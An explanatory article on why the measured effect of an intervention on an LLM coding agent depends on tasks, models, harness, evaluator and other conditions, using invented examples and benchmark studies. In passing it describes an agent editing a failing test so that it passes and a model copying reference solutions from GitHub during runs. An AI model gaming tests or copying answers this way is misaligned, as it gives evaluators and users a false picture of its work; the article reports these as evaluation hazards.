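# How far a measured effect on an LLM agent holds: tasks, models, harness, wording, comparison, evaluator, aggregation and time horizon

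## What a reported effect consists of

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is an LLM joined to software that lets it open files, run commands, read the results and act again, for dozens or hundreds of steps. Coding agents, which fix and extend software, are a familiar kind. Developers and researchers try to make agents better or safer by adding a sentence to the instructions, supplying a file of background on the project, putting a safeguard in front of a dangerous tool, or training the model further. Each of these changes is an intervention. In studies of interventions, researchers often report the effect as a single number, the percentage-point difference between the share of tasks the agent solved with the intervention and the share it solved without it.

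The size of a measured effect depends on the intervention and also on the tasks, the model, the software around the model and the scoring method. With other choices, the same intervention could have produced a smaller effect, no effect or a negative one.

Effects in other fields also depend on the conditions around them. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, a standard textbook on experiments in the social sciences, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) borrow an account of causes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. A match starts a forest fire only where there is oxygen, dry leaves and no rain, so the match is one necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to start the fire. Their research example is Endostatin, a drug that a Boston team reported to shrink tumours. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result, even with drug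 shipped from Boston, until scientists travelled there to learn how to make, transport and store it. When an instruction to a coding agent works, it likewise depends on other conditions.

### One run, from task to score

A developer might add the sentence "run the tests before you finish" to a coding agent's instructions. Many software projects include tests, which are small programs that check whether the code still does what it should. The developer hopes that an agent that runs them will catch its own mistakes.

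A researcher who wants to know whether the sentence helps must first pick tasks, say 200 reported bugs from open-source projects. This choice affects the result, because the sentence cannot help in a project without tests. The researcher then picks a model and a harness, the software around the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an LLM agent as a model together with its harness. It divides the harness into six parts: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and governance.

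Nearly all of these components can change the effect of the added sentence. The context manager puts it at the top or the end of the model's input, once or at every step, and in a long run may later drop it to make room. Suppose the model responds with a command to run the tests. The action interface may execute the command, or fail because the sandbox lacks a library. The observation interface then returns the output, which may be all four thousand lines or only the last fifty. Files that the tests leave behind may stay in the store or be deleted before the next step. The control loop counts steps and at some point ends the run. If the verification layer automatically runs the tests before accepting a final answer, the added sentence may have little further effect.

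Even incidental text can affect a result. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes an agent's world as three documents: the policy it works under, the descriptions of its tools, and the error messages those tools return. The researchers first changed all three together, which could show that the surroundings matter but not which part. When they changed one at a time, each change was associated with a lower rate of what the study counts as collapse. These separate effects did not add up to the effect of changing all three, and a pre-registered prediction that the error messages would account for the effect was wrong. The researchers limit their claims to these findings in the configuration they tested.

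Each run produces a changed code base, which an evaluator then scores. The evaluator can be a hidden set of tests, a human reviewer, or another model with a rubric. The researcher repeats the run because agents rarely do the same thing twice, then decides how to handle runs that crashed and combines the scores into one figure. The researcher does the same for the comparison arm, the runs without the sentence, and subtracts that second figure from the first to get the effect.

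### The effect as a function of eight arguments

The choices in that story fall under eight headings, and the effect can carry them explicitly:

Δ(T, M, H, W, C, E, R, O) = R[scores with W] − R[scores under C]

Evaluator E produces both sets of scores from runs of model M in harness H on tasks T, with each run observed up to horizon O. A configuration is one choice of value for each of the eight components. Here is a possible configuration for the running example, with invented details:

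| Argument | Setting in the example |
|---|---|
| T, tasks | 200 reported bugs from open-source projects |
| M, model | one version of one model, at one reasoning-effort setting |
| H, harness | harness A |
| W, wording | "run the tests before you finish", once, at the end of the opening instructions |
| C, comparison arm | the same opening instructions without the sentence |
| E, evaluator | a hidden set of tests for each bug |
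| R, aggregation rule | mean over three runs per task, with crashed runs counted as failures |
| O, observation horizon | at most 100 steps |

Reporting "+10 points" without the tasks, models, harness, wording, comparison, evaluator, aggregation and time horizon behind it is like giving a function's value without its inputs. Indexing an effect means stating these inputs alongside its value.

If harness A is better than harness B by the same amount with and without the sentence, the effect is the same in both harnesses, because subtracting the score without the sentence from the score with it removes A's advantage. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a statistical study of agent leaderboards, similarly notes that a task that is equally hard for every system does not change their ranking, provided that all of them faced it. The effect differs only when a condition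 changes how much the intervention does. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size is the difference in the effect between two conditions.

### An average that describes neither harness

Suppose the researcher runs the whole experiment twice, in two harnesses, with everything else fixed. The numbers are again invented.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
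| Harness A | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Harness B | 58% | 56% | −2 |
| Average | 54% | 58% | +4 |

The interaction is 10 − (−2) = 12 points, three times the average effect. A plausible explanation is that harness A runs tests only when the model asks for them, so the sentence adds a missing check, while harness B already runs them after every edit, so the sentence only uses up steps. Developers who see only the average of +4 will undervalue the sentence if they use harness A, and will add it even though it hurts performance if they use harness B.

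The +4 average also depends on weighting the two harnesses equally. If five in six runs used harness B, the average would be zero.

Some interactions come from the scale of measurement. If the sentence multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 everywhere, it raises a success rate of 50% to 60%, but a rate of 90% only to about 93%. The gain is 10 points in the first case and 3 in the second, although the effect on the odds is the same. Hardy and colleagues model successes and failures in log-odds, partly to avoid distortions near 0% and 100%. But this kind of change of scale can't turn a gain into a loss, so the −2 in harness B needs a different explanation.

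Shadish and colleagues argue that the better test of whether an effect generalizes is often whether its sign stays the same, since almost no effect in the social world keeps exactly the same size everywhere. They make an exception where small differences matter greatly, as with deaths. An effect that shrinks from 10 points to 3 passes this test, but the effect in the table fails because its sign changes.

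Real averages can also hide differences between models. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), four models each handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses, and the outcome was how often the agent complied with banking conduct rules. Pooled over the models, the harnesses had similar scores, from 87.3% to 92.1%. But qwen3.8-flash-next scored 93.6% in a harness with a reviewer and 82.1% in one where it could access the policy only through search, while the harness made no detectable difference for deepseek-v4.1-flash. A test of whether harness effects differ across models gave p = 0.07, which is only suggestive.

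That comparison varies the harness itself. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) is a closer parallel for an added intervention. It studies agents that spoil correct work when a user falsely accuses them of error. One remedy cut GPT-5.6-Sol's overall damage score by 27 points in the Claude Code harness and by 13 in the Codex harness.

### Facets, variance shares and the generalizability coefficient

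A table is enough to compare results from two harnesses, but results from ten harnesses, six models and a dozen wordings need a summary. The usual one comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The theory's basic term is the facet, a condition of measurement that could have been set differently and that the analyst treats as one source of variation in the results. In a school examination, the questions and the examiners are both facets. In an agent study, any of the eight arguments, such as the harness or the wording, could be a facet.

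A variance share is the fraction of all the variation in a set of results that belongs to one source. The four success rates in the invented table (50, 60, 58 and 56) have a mean of 56 and a variance of 14. The general difference between the harnesses accounts for 1 of that 14, the average effect of the sentence for 4, and the interaction between sentence and harness for 9, or about 64%. The interaction of 12 points measures how far the effect moves, in units a developer cares about. The 64% share only compares one source with the others in the same data, and it could be just as large if the differences between the success rates were all a tenth of their size.

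The generalizability coefficient builds on such shares. It is the variance one wants to detect, divided by that variance plus the variance that would change if the chosen facets were different next time. It lies between 0 and 1, and gives the share of observed variance that would persist if someone sampled those facets afresh. Under standard assumptions it is also the squared correlation between the scores observed and the scores one would get by averaging over all conditions of the relevant kind. A coefficient of 0.25 thus means a correlation of 0.5. (The full formulas belong with the estimation of how far an effect carries.)

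Whether variance counts as signal or error depends on the claim. Variance from how well a model fits its harness is signal for a company choosing the two together, but error for someone ranking models alone. Hardy and colleagues calculated a coefficient for each case from the same data on nine agent benchmarks. It ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking model-and-harness systems, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the underlying models.

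These coefficients can be very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the method to five models, four harnesses and four safety benchmarks to test whether a model's position relative to the others would hold when the harness or benchmark changed. The coefficient was 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, and three reanalyses gave 0.00, 0.37 and 0.58. Five models are too few to estimate it precisely. The estimate that 58.8% of the random variance lay in the interaction of model and benchmark is more informative, because it means that which model looked safe depended heavily on the benchmark. Both this study and Hardy's give coefficients for the standing of models and not for the effect of an intervention, though the same calculation would work for one.

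In all such analyses, a facet has to vary before its share of the variance can be estimated. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) applies this to evaluators. If a single judge model under a single prompt scores every response, the judge's errors mix with the differences between responses and between rubric items, and no later calculation can separate them. A high reliability figure from such data describes the whole measurement setup, not the judge alone.

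How much a facet matters has to be measured in each case, and it may turn out to matter little. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as samples from the wider range of prompts that people use. It argues from the full variance decomposition that prompts, including their interaction with the model, contributed little variance compared with other sources.

### Three ways for a reported effect to fail

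Suppose a study reports +10 for the test-running sentence, but a developer who adopts it sees no improvement. At least three things may have gone wrong.

A reported effect may not be real. For example, the provider may have updated the model between the runs with the sentence and the runs without it, and the update may have caused the difference. Internal validity concerns whether the intervention caused the observed difference. Shadish and colleagues separate this from a prior question, statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether there is a dependable difference to explain. With few runs there may be none, and small studies that do reach significance tend to overestimate the effect. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* acknowledges this risk for its own results, along with doubt that its design could distinguish differences of the observed size from drift between batches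 of runs.

An effect can also be real even though the score does not measure what the study says it measures. Suppose the evaluator gives credit for a run in which all visible tests pass. An agent told to run the tests may find that one fails and edit the test so that it passes. The instruction has then raised the score without improving the code. This is a failure of construct validity, which concerns whether the particular things a researcher did and counted support the general terms used to describe the result, such as "solves more bugs".

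The remaining possibility is that the sentence improved the code in the study but does not improve it in the developer's own setting. This is a question of external validity, which is whether a causal relationship holds across other units, settings, treatments and outcomes. The textbook lists the threats to external validity as interactions. One of its examples shows the same pattern as the harness table, with a programme for drug abusers that worked in rural areas but not in cities. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem as a gap between a source distribution, from which the evaluation drew its raters and outputs, and the target distribution at deployment. In its example, researchers want to know how toxic a reply seems to one demographic group but collect ratings from crowdworkers in general.

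The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Another thousand runs in harness A will reduce the noise, but they will not fix a bad evaluator or show what happens in harness B. A failure of the third kind does not mean the original study was wrong, because the sentence did add 10 points in harness A. The mistake is inferring that it would do so elsewhere. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts the textbook's scheme to trials where people work with or without AI, recommends treating a single study as informative about "a specific configuration" and not about the effects of AI in general.

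### Older lists, and what agents add to them

The practice of listing an experiment's conditions comes from Cronbach. According to Shadish and colleagues, he noted in 1982 that every experiment consists of units (usually people), treatments, observations and settings, which he abbreviated by their initials. Lower-case utos stands for the instances a study actually sampled, UTOS for the domain its question is about, and *UTOS, with an asterisk, for units, treatments, variables and settings that nobody observed directly. He argued that most questions about external validity concern the last of these, because they come up after the study is over. Some scientists reply that a study has to answer only the questions it posed. Shadish and colleagues side with Cronbach, arguing that policy and research both constantly need inferences to cases not yet studied.

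Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) argue in *What Is Your Estimand?* that for every quantitative study, researchers should be able to state the estimand, the quantity they are trying to estimate, in precise terms that do not depend on any statistical model. In the running example, "the effect of telling agents to run tests" is too vague to qualify. A Δ with each argument set to a value or a stated range would be precise enough.

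Four entries are too few for an agent study. "Units" has to cover both tasks and models, which researchers sample separately, often using hundreds of tasks but only a handful of models. "Treatments" can cover both the wording and the comparison arm, but a study may give the exact wording and barely describe the comparison arm.

The harness can change an intervention's measured effect. It delivers the intervention, may cut it from the context halfway through a run, and sometimes already does what the intervention is meant to make the agent do.

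"Observations" would have to cover both the evaluator and the aggregation rule. In a trial with people, each person usually receives the treatment once, but an agent can attempt the same task fifty times from an identical start. A researcher may then report the mean result, the best of the fifty, or the share of tasks on which all fifty attempts succeeded. The sentence about tests could raise one of these measures and lower another.

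Cronbach's scheme includes time within treatments, observations and settings rather than listing it separately. Shadish and colleagues occasionally treat it separately because it can cut across the other elements. For agents, it should be listed separately because the time horizon is often just a limit the researcher sets. With a limit of 30 steps, an agent that runs a slow test suite may have too few steps left to finish a repair, whereas running the same suite would use little of a 300-step limit.

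## The tasks and models on which the effect was measured

Suppose the researcher in the running example starts with ten bugs instead of 200. The agent attempts each bug ten times with the sentence "run the tests before you finish" and ten times without it. These are the invented results:

| Task | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100% each | 100% each | 0 |
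| 4 and 5 | 0% each | 0% each | 0 |
| 6 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 7 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 8 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 9 | 20% | 70% | +50 |
| 10 | 30% | 80% | +50 |
| Average | 50% | 60% | +10 |

The sentence added 50 points on tasks 9 and 10 and nothing on the other eight, so the average effect is +10 points. Without task 10 the average would be about 5.6 points, and without tasks 9 and 10 it would be zero.

Tasks 9 and 10 may come from projects whose tests finish in seconds and cover the faulty code. If so, developers with many such projects would gain far more than 10 points from the sentence, while those whose projects have few tests would gain nothing. If the researcher publishes the effect for each kind of task, readers can reweight the average to match their own mix of tasks. But only two tasks gained, so nobody can tell whether the speed of the tests, their coverage or something else the two projects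 share made the difference.

We would learn little about other bugs by running the same ten more often. The standard deviation of the effect across tasks is about 21 points, so the standard error of the average is 21/√10, or 6.7 points. If the ten bugs are a random sample from a larger collection, a 95% interval for the average effect in that collection runs from roughly −5 to +25 points. This calculation assumes the effect on each task is known exactly, so a thousand runs per task would not narrow the interval. Testing two hundred bugs with the same mix would narrow it to between about 7 and 13 points.

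### Floors and ceilings

The agent already solved tasks 1 to 3 every time, so the added sentence could not improve the results (a ceiling effect). Tasks 4 and 5 may be so hard that no added sentence would help, which would be a floor effect. If the agent solves a task in a share p of runs without the intervention, the effect on that task must lie between −p and 1 − p, which leaves little room to detect a benefit on easy tasks or harm on hard ones.

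The best models score close to the maximum on some benchmarks, which are standard task sets for comparing models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised a popular benchmark built from real changes to open-source software. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 revised tasks. Even a perfect instruction could raise that score by only 0.6 percentage points, while a bad one could bring it close to zero. Haiku 5.5 solved 87.2%, so its score could rise by up to 12.8 points. If the test-running sentence added 6 points for Haiku 5.5 and 0.3 for Opus 5, the whole difference might arise because Opus 5 had less room to improve.

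The same benchmark has a subset of 51 hard tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 94.9% of the full set but 58.8% of this subset, so its score has plenty of room to rise. Opus 5 still solves all but one of the 51, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Because the subset is small, each task changes the score by about two points.

Difficulty also changes the size of an effect between these extremes. In the earlier example, the sentence multiplied the odds of success by 1.5, which raised a 50% success rate by 10 points. The same multiplier would raise a 2% success rate by only about 1 point.

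Researchers sometimes keep only the tasks that the agent failed, so that scores have room to rise. They then need to rerun the agent on those tasks without the change being tested, and use the new runs as the baseline. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, and the researcher keeps the tasks it failed in one run. The score for that run on those tasks is 0% by selection. A second run with a useless sentence added to the prompt will score about 50%, and the sentence will seem to have added 50 points.

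### Broken and previously seen tasks

Some tasks have success rates near zero because the tasks are broken. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects, and hidden tests decide whether an agent's fix counts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For instance, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

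That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. Suppose no agent can pass them, and that on the other 418 the test-running sentence raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. The researcher would then measure 41.8% and 50.2% across all 500 tasks. The faulty tasks lower each score by 8 to 10 points but the effect by only 1.6 points, because most of the loss is common to both arms and cancels when the scores are subtracted.

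Broken tasks can also create a measured effect. If a hidden test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a file about the project's naming conventions may help the agent guess it. The score then rises, although the code written without the file may have been just as good.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

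Some of these faults make tasks too easy. The engineers judged weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. If the test-running sentence leads an agent to finish a fix it would otherwise have left incomplete, but both versions pass the hidden tests, the evaluator records no effect.

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Their total is higher than OpenAI's partly because it includes many tasks whose only individual fault was in the grading files. Repairing those files can change which runs count as successes even if the task description stays the same.

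A model may also have seen a task and its solution during training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each reproduced the human-written fix, or exact wording from the problem description, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it mentioned in its reasoning a parameter that the Django web framework had added around version 4.1. The hidden tests required this parameter, though the task description did not.

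Contamination raises scores but often lowers the measured effect of an intervention. Suppose a model has memorized the fixes for 100 of 500 tasks and succeeds on them with or without the test-running sentence. On the other 400, the sentence again raises success from 50% to 60%. Across all 500, success rises from 60% to 68%, so both scores are too high and the measured effect is 8 points instead of 10. Contamination could also inflate an effect if the intervention helps the model recall memorized fixes. A file describing the project's version history might do this, and its apparent benefit would then vanish on new bugs. OpenAI's audits examined scores, not interventions, so they don't show how often either happens.

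Agents can also copy a solution during the run. While revising SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. With GitHub accessible, an instruction to search the web for related discussions could have looked very effective just because it led the model to solutions it could copy.

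### Skill documents and the spread behind an average

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports its results task by task, which makes it easier to see how much an effect varies between tasks. It measured the effect of skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts or examples, that tell an agent how to carry out a class of tasks. The first version, from February 2026, covered 84 tasks in 11 domains. Seven combinations of model and harness attempted each task five times without skills and five times with skills that people had selected for it. Scripts scored each attempt as pass or fail. The skills raised the average pass rate from about 24% to about 41%, a reported effect of 16.2 percentage points.

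The effect varied greatly between domains, as a selection of them shows:

| Domain | Without skills | With skills | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 34.2% | 86.1% | +51.9 |
| Manufacturing | 1.0% | 42.9% | +41.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 20.8% | 44.0% | +23.2 |
| Finance | 12.5% | 27.6% | +15.1 |
| Mathematics | 41.3% | 47.3% | +6.0 |
| Software engineering | 34.4% | 38.9% | +4.5 |

A high starting pass rate can't explain the small gain in software engineering, because healthcare had almost the same pass rate without skills and gained more than eleven times as much. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where the models' training data contain little about the procedures involved. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The figures for each domain are also uncertain, because the 84 tasks are spread across 11 domains, an average of fewer than eight each.

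Individual tasks differed even more. On a coin-counting task, skills raised the pass rate from 2.9% to 88.6%. The four largest gains listed in the paper together contribute 3.8 of the 16.2 points, and the other 80 tasks have an average effect of about 13 points. So a few tasks contribute substantially to the result, but unlike in the ten-task example, they don't produce all of it.

Skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks. Some of these drops are probably noise. With 35 runs in each condition and a pass rate near 30%, the difference has a standard error of up to 11 points, and three of the four drops highlighted in the paper are between 11 and 15 points. The fourth, a drop of 39.3 points on a task about merging taxonomies, is too large to attribute to noise. Li and colleagues suggest that skills can add conflicting or unnecessary guidance to tasks that the models already handle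 well.

The average also depends on how the tasks and skills were selected for the benchmark. Reviewers ran candidate tasks with and without skills and rejected those that agents could solve without guidance. The admission criteria in a later version require a task to be significantly easier with skills. The benchmark thus favours tasks on which skills have an effect. Li and colleagues also took the skills from the top quarter of those they had rated, which they call an optimistic scenario. These skills had an average quality score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills in general.

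*SkillBuffBench* (2026) argues that nearly all the evidence on skills comes from studies in which someone picked the right skill for the task. In practice an agent has to choose from whatever is installed. The paper describes a design for comparing no skill, a hand-picked skill and the agent's own choice, but does not yet report results.

Studies that use the same benchmark may test different tasks. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) uses the 87 tasks of SkillsBench release 1.1. An earlier study of methods for improving skills used 86 tasks, of which 79 are in the newer set, and another study used 85. Some of the shared tasks have since had their instructions, skills or environments changed. The paper therefore warns against comparing its results directly with those of the two earlier studies.

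### Whether a pattern of effects carries over

A breakdown by task would be more useful if the same pattern held across models. A developer could then use a published study to predict which kinds of task would gain from an instruction on a different model.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested a version of this idea outside of agents. A persona is a short description of someone the model is told to answer as, such as a person with a high tolerance for risk. The researchers changed one attribute of the persona at a time, 57 in all, and measured in log-odds how far the model's preference between two answers shifted. They did this for seven pairs of models, each pair being an earlier and a later training stage of one model.

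Multipliers describe how training changed these effects. If an attribute had an effect x before training, its predicted effect after training is g·x. The simplest rule, called shared scaling, uses one g for every attribute and every kind of question. The richer rule uses a separate g for each combination of attribute and kind of question, and these separate multipliers form the pattern that might carry over.

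Within a single pair, the pattern carried over modestly to new questions. The researchers fitted the multipliers on 181 questions and predicted the effects on 45 new ones. The richer rule did better than shared scaling in six of the seven pairs, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. The new questions were of the same three kinds (opinions, decisions and social judgments), so this test does not show whether the pattern holds for other kinds of task.

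Transfer between models worked less well. The researchers applied the pattern from each of the seven pairs to each of the other six, adjusting its overall strength to fit the new model. The borrowed pattern predicted worse than shared scaling fitted on the new model alone in 40 of the 42 cases, and significantly worse in 29.

A more flexible method, which can ignore the borrowed pattern entirely, removed these losses. But it did not do significantly better than shared scaling in any of the 42 cases, and the median improvement was close to zero. Most of the apparent success of transfer therefore came from measurements on the new model.

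These negative results concern the accuracy of predictions. The pattern of which persona effects grow more than others failed to carry over. This does not mean that the effects changed sign between models, and training generally left their direction unchanged.

Results were mixed when the prompt changed. After the researchers reworded it, newly fitted multipliers beat the rescaled old ones in all six pairs tested. When they changed only the examples in the prompt, the old pattern still improved on shared scaling in four of six. Multipliers from before and after rewording could have correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but these fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once the researchers subtracted the average multiplier. The high correlations mostly reflected the overall size of the multipliers, so they are little help in predicting where an effect will be large.

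This study used small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that chose between two fixed answers, so agents may behave differently. Still, if the sentence about running tests helped one model mainly on projects with fast tests, a developer should check that the pattern holds for the next model before relying on it.

### What a handful of models can represent

Zhou and colleagues do not treat the 42 transfers as independent replications, because each pair of models takes part in 12 of them and two of the pairs, Tülu and Llama-3.1, start from the same base model. Most agent studies have a similar problem, because the few models they test are often related.

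Researchers usually choose models that they can access and afford. Zhou and colleagues needed models whose developers had released the version before further training, which ruled out the leading commercial systems. The first version of SkillsBench used seven models from three companies, including four of Anthropic's Claude models. Neither study drew its models at random from a list of all models, and such a list would soon be out of date. So an interval for models in general calculated from them has a much weaker basis than an interval for bugs sampled from a known collection.

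Models from one developer share training data and methods, so they may respond to an intervention in similar ways. Li and colleagues point out that the Claude models' training covered the format in which the skills were written, which may give those models an advantage. All seven models in the first version gained from skills. The probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 128 if each model were an independent coin toss, but 1 in 8 if each developer counted as one toss.

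Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If the effects for n models have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, four models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

The first version of SkillsBench, which tested seven models, gave a good estimate of the average effect of skills but greatly understated how much it varied. The later version tested 15 models from eight developers and expanded the task set to 87. Three of the models ran in two harnesses each, making 18 combinations of model and harness. The average effect hardly changed, at 16.6 points, but effects for individual combinations ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points, compared with 13.6 to 23.3 in the first version. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks.

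A developer who plans to use a particular model needs results for that exact model, not just for its family. In the first version of SkillsBench, skills raised Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate by 23.3 percentage points, from 22.0% to 45.3%. In the same harness, they raised the pass rate of its successor, Opus 4.6, by only 13.9 points, from 30.6% to 44.5%. The two models performed about equally with skills, so most of the difference in gain came from Opus 4.6's higher pass rate without them. Some of this may be noise, but it is what one would expect if Opus 4.6 could already do part of what Opus 4.5 needed the skills to do.

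A report needs to give the model's reasoning setting as well as its version number. Many current models have a setting that controls how much they think before they act, and Dan and colleagues report it for every model they tested. An agent on a high setting may run the tests without prompting and gain nothing from the added sentence. Providers can also update a model without changing the name they sell it under, so a report needs the exact identifier and the dates of the runs. For open models, numerical precision can matter too. When Zhou and colleagues reran Qwen2.5 with more precise arithmetic, some of their results on detailed persona profiles changed.

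### How an effect dates

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has run two trials measuring how permission to use AI affects the time programmers take to finish their work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. When developers used AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

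Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their task time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues cautioned that the finding did not show AI to be useless in other settings, and that later models might well speed up developers in the same setting.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. It covered ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

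The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is not a reliable measure of AI progress over those months, because both of the new intervals include zero and METR itself calls the new data an unreliable signal. By then many developers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part for that reason, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. In the ten-task example, holding back tasks would be like removing tasks 9 and 10 before measuring the average.

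After the random assignment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. Some worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier about taking part.

METR concludes that its estimate probably understates how much AI speeds up these developers, and that they probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of the increase. The models, developers, pay and choice of tasks all differed between the two trials, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

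Some of this selection already occurred in the first trial. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

A separate analysis by METR (2026) did not require anyone to work without AI. It used 5,305 transcripts of seven METR technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared these estimates with the time the staff had actually spent. The work appeared to go 1.5 to 13 times faster, which the analysis treats as a soft upper bound on the real gain. The staff had chosen to do all of these tasks with Claude Code, whereas the second trial had lost many of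 the tasks for which developers most wanted AI. The two estimates therefore err in opposite directions, and the average speedup across all of a developer's work probably lies between them.

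## The harness around the model

Two developers can use the same model version on the same bugs and still get different effects from the sentence "run the tests before you finish", because their harnesses differ. The invented harnesses A and B differed only in that B ran the tests automatically, but real harnesses differ in many ways.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, reduce a harness to three procedures. C builds the context, which is the text the model receives at a given step. U carries out the action that the model returns and updates the record of the run. T determines when to stop. If s_t stands for everything stored by step t (history, files, plan, remaining budget), the agent repeats

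c_t = C(s_t),  a_t ~ π(· | c_t),  (o_t, s_{t+1}) ~ U(s_t, a_t)

until T signals a stop. Here π is the model, a_t is its action and o_t is the result of that action. The model never receives s_t itself, only c_t. An instruction can therefore influence a step only if C puts it in the context for that step, or puts in something the agent did earlier because of it.

### From the context to the stopping rule

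The settings of three harnesses for coding tasks show how much an effect could change from one harness to another. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a minimal harness, an improved one and a full one. They did not test an instruction to run tests, so what follows about that instruction is inferred from the harness settings.

The minimal harness gave the model every earlier step in order, up to about 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The improved harness capped the context at 32,000 tokens. It kept recent steps, summarised older ones and added the five older steps that a keyword search ranked as most relevant. The sentence about tests may stand out more in the shorter context, but compression can undo the sentence's benefit later in the run. Suppose the agent runs the tests at step 10 and three fail. If the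 summary at step 25 records only that the agent ran the tests, the agent has lost the result it needed.

An agent can't follow an instruction without the tools it requires. The minimal harness listed every tool with a long description, while the other two listed a smaller set chosen for the task. Some harnesses hide tools behind a search function to save context, so the model has to find a tool before it can call it. Wang and colleagues found that this could instead use more tokens or lower accuracy. A harness can also remove a tool altogether. The evaluation protocol that Dan and colleagues use for SWE-Bench Pro V2 disables web tools that some harnesses run outside the sandbox, so an instruction to look things up online would have no effect there.

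Next, the harness turns the model's reply into a command. The minimal harness allowed one reply in the wrong format, and the improved one corrected common formatting errors. An instruction that leads the agent to issue more commands also gives this step more chances to fail.

When a network fault makes a test command fail, the minimal harness returns the raw error and leaves the model to deal with it. The other two retry the command up to three times. The same instruction could then help in two of the harnesses and only use up steps in the third.

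The full harness also checked the agent's work after each step. According to the run logs, agents in the improved harness sometimes treated a failed command, or a test command that had selected no tests, as useful evidence. They also submitted patches that fixed the target test but broke others. The full harness often flagged these problems before submission. It might therefore strengthen the effect of the sentence about tests by alerting an agent that its test command ran nothing. It might also duplicate that effect by catching broken tests even if the agent hadn't been told to look for them.

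All three harnesses stopped after 50 steps and allowed 120 seconds per step. A three-minute test suite could not finish within one step, so the sentence would have drawbacks but no benefit.

### The same safeguards in four harnesses

Most harness studies compare scores rather than the effects of an added intervention. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* is more useful here because it tests the same three interventions in four harnesses on its benchmark, CAVE-Bench.

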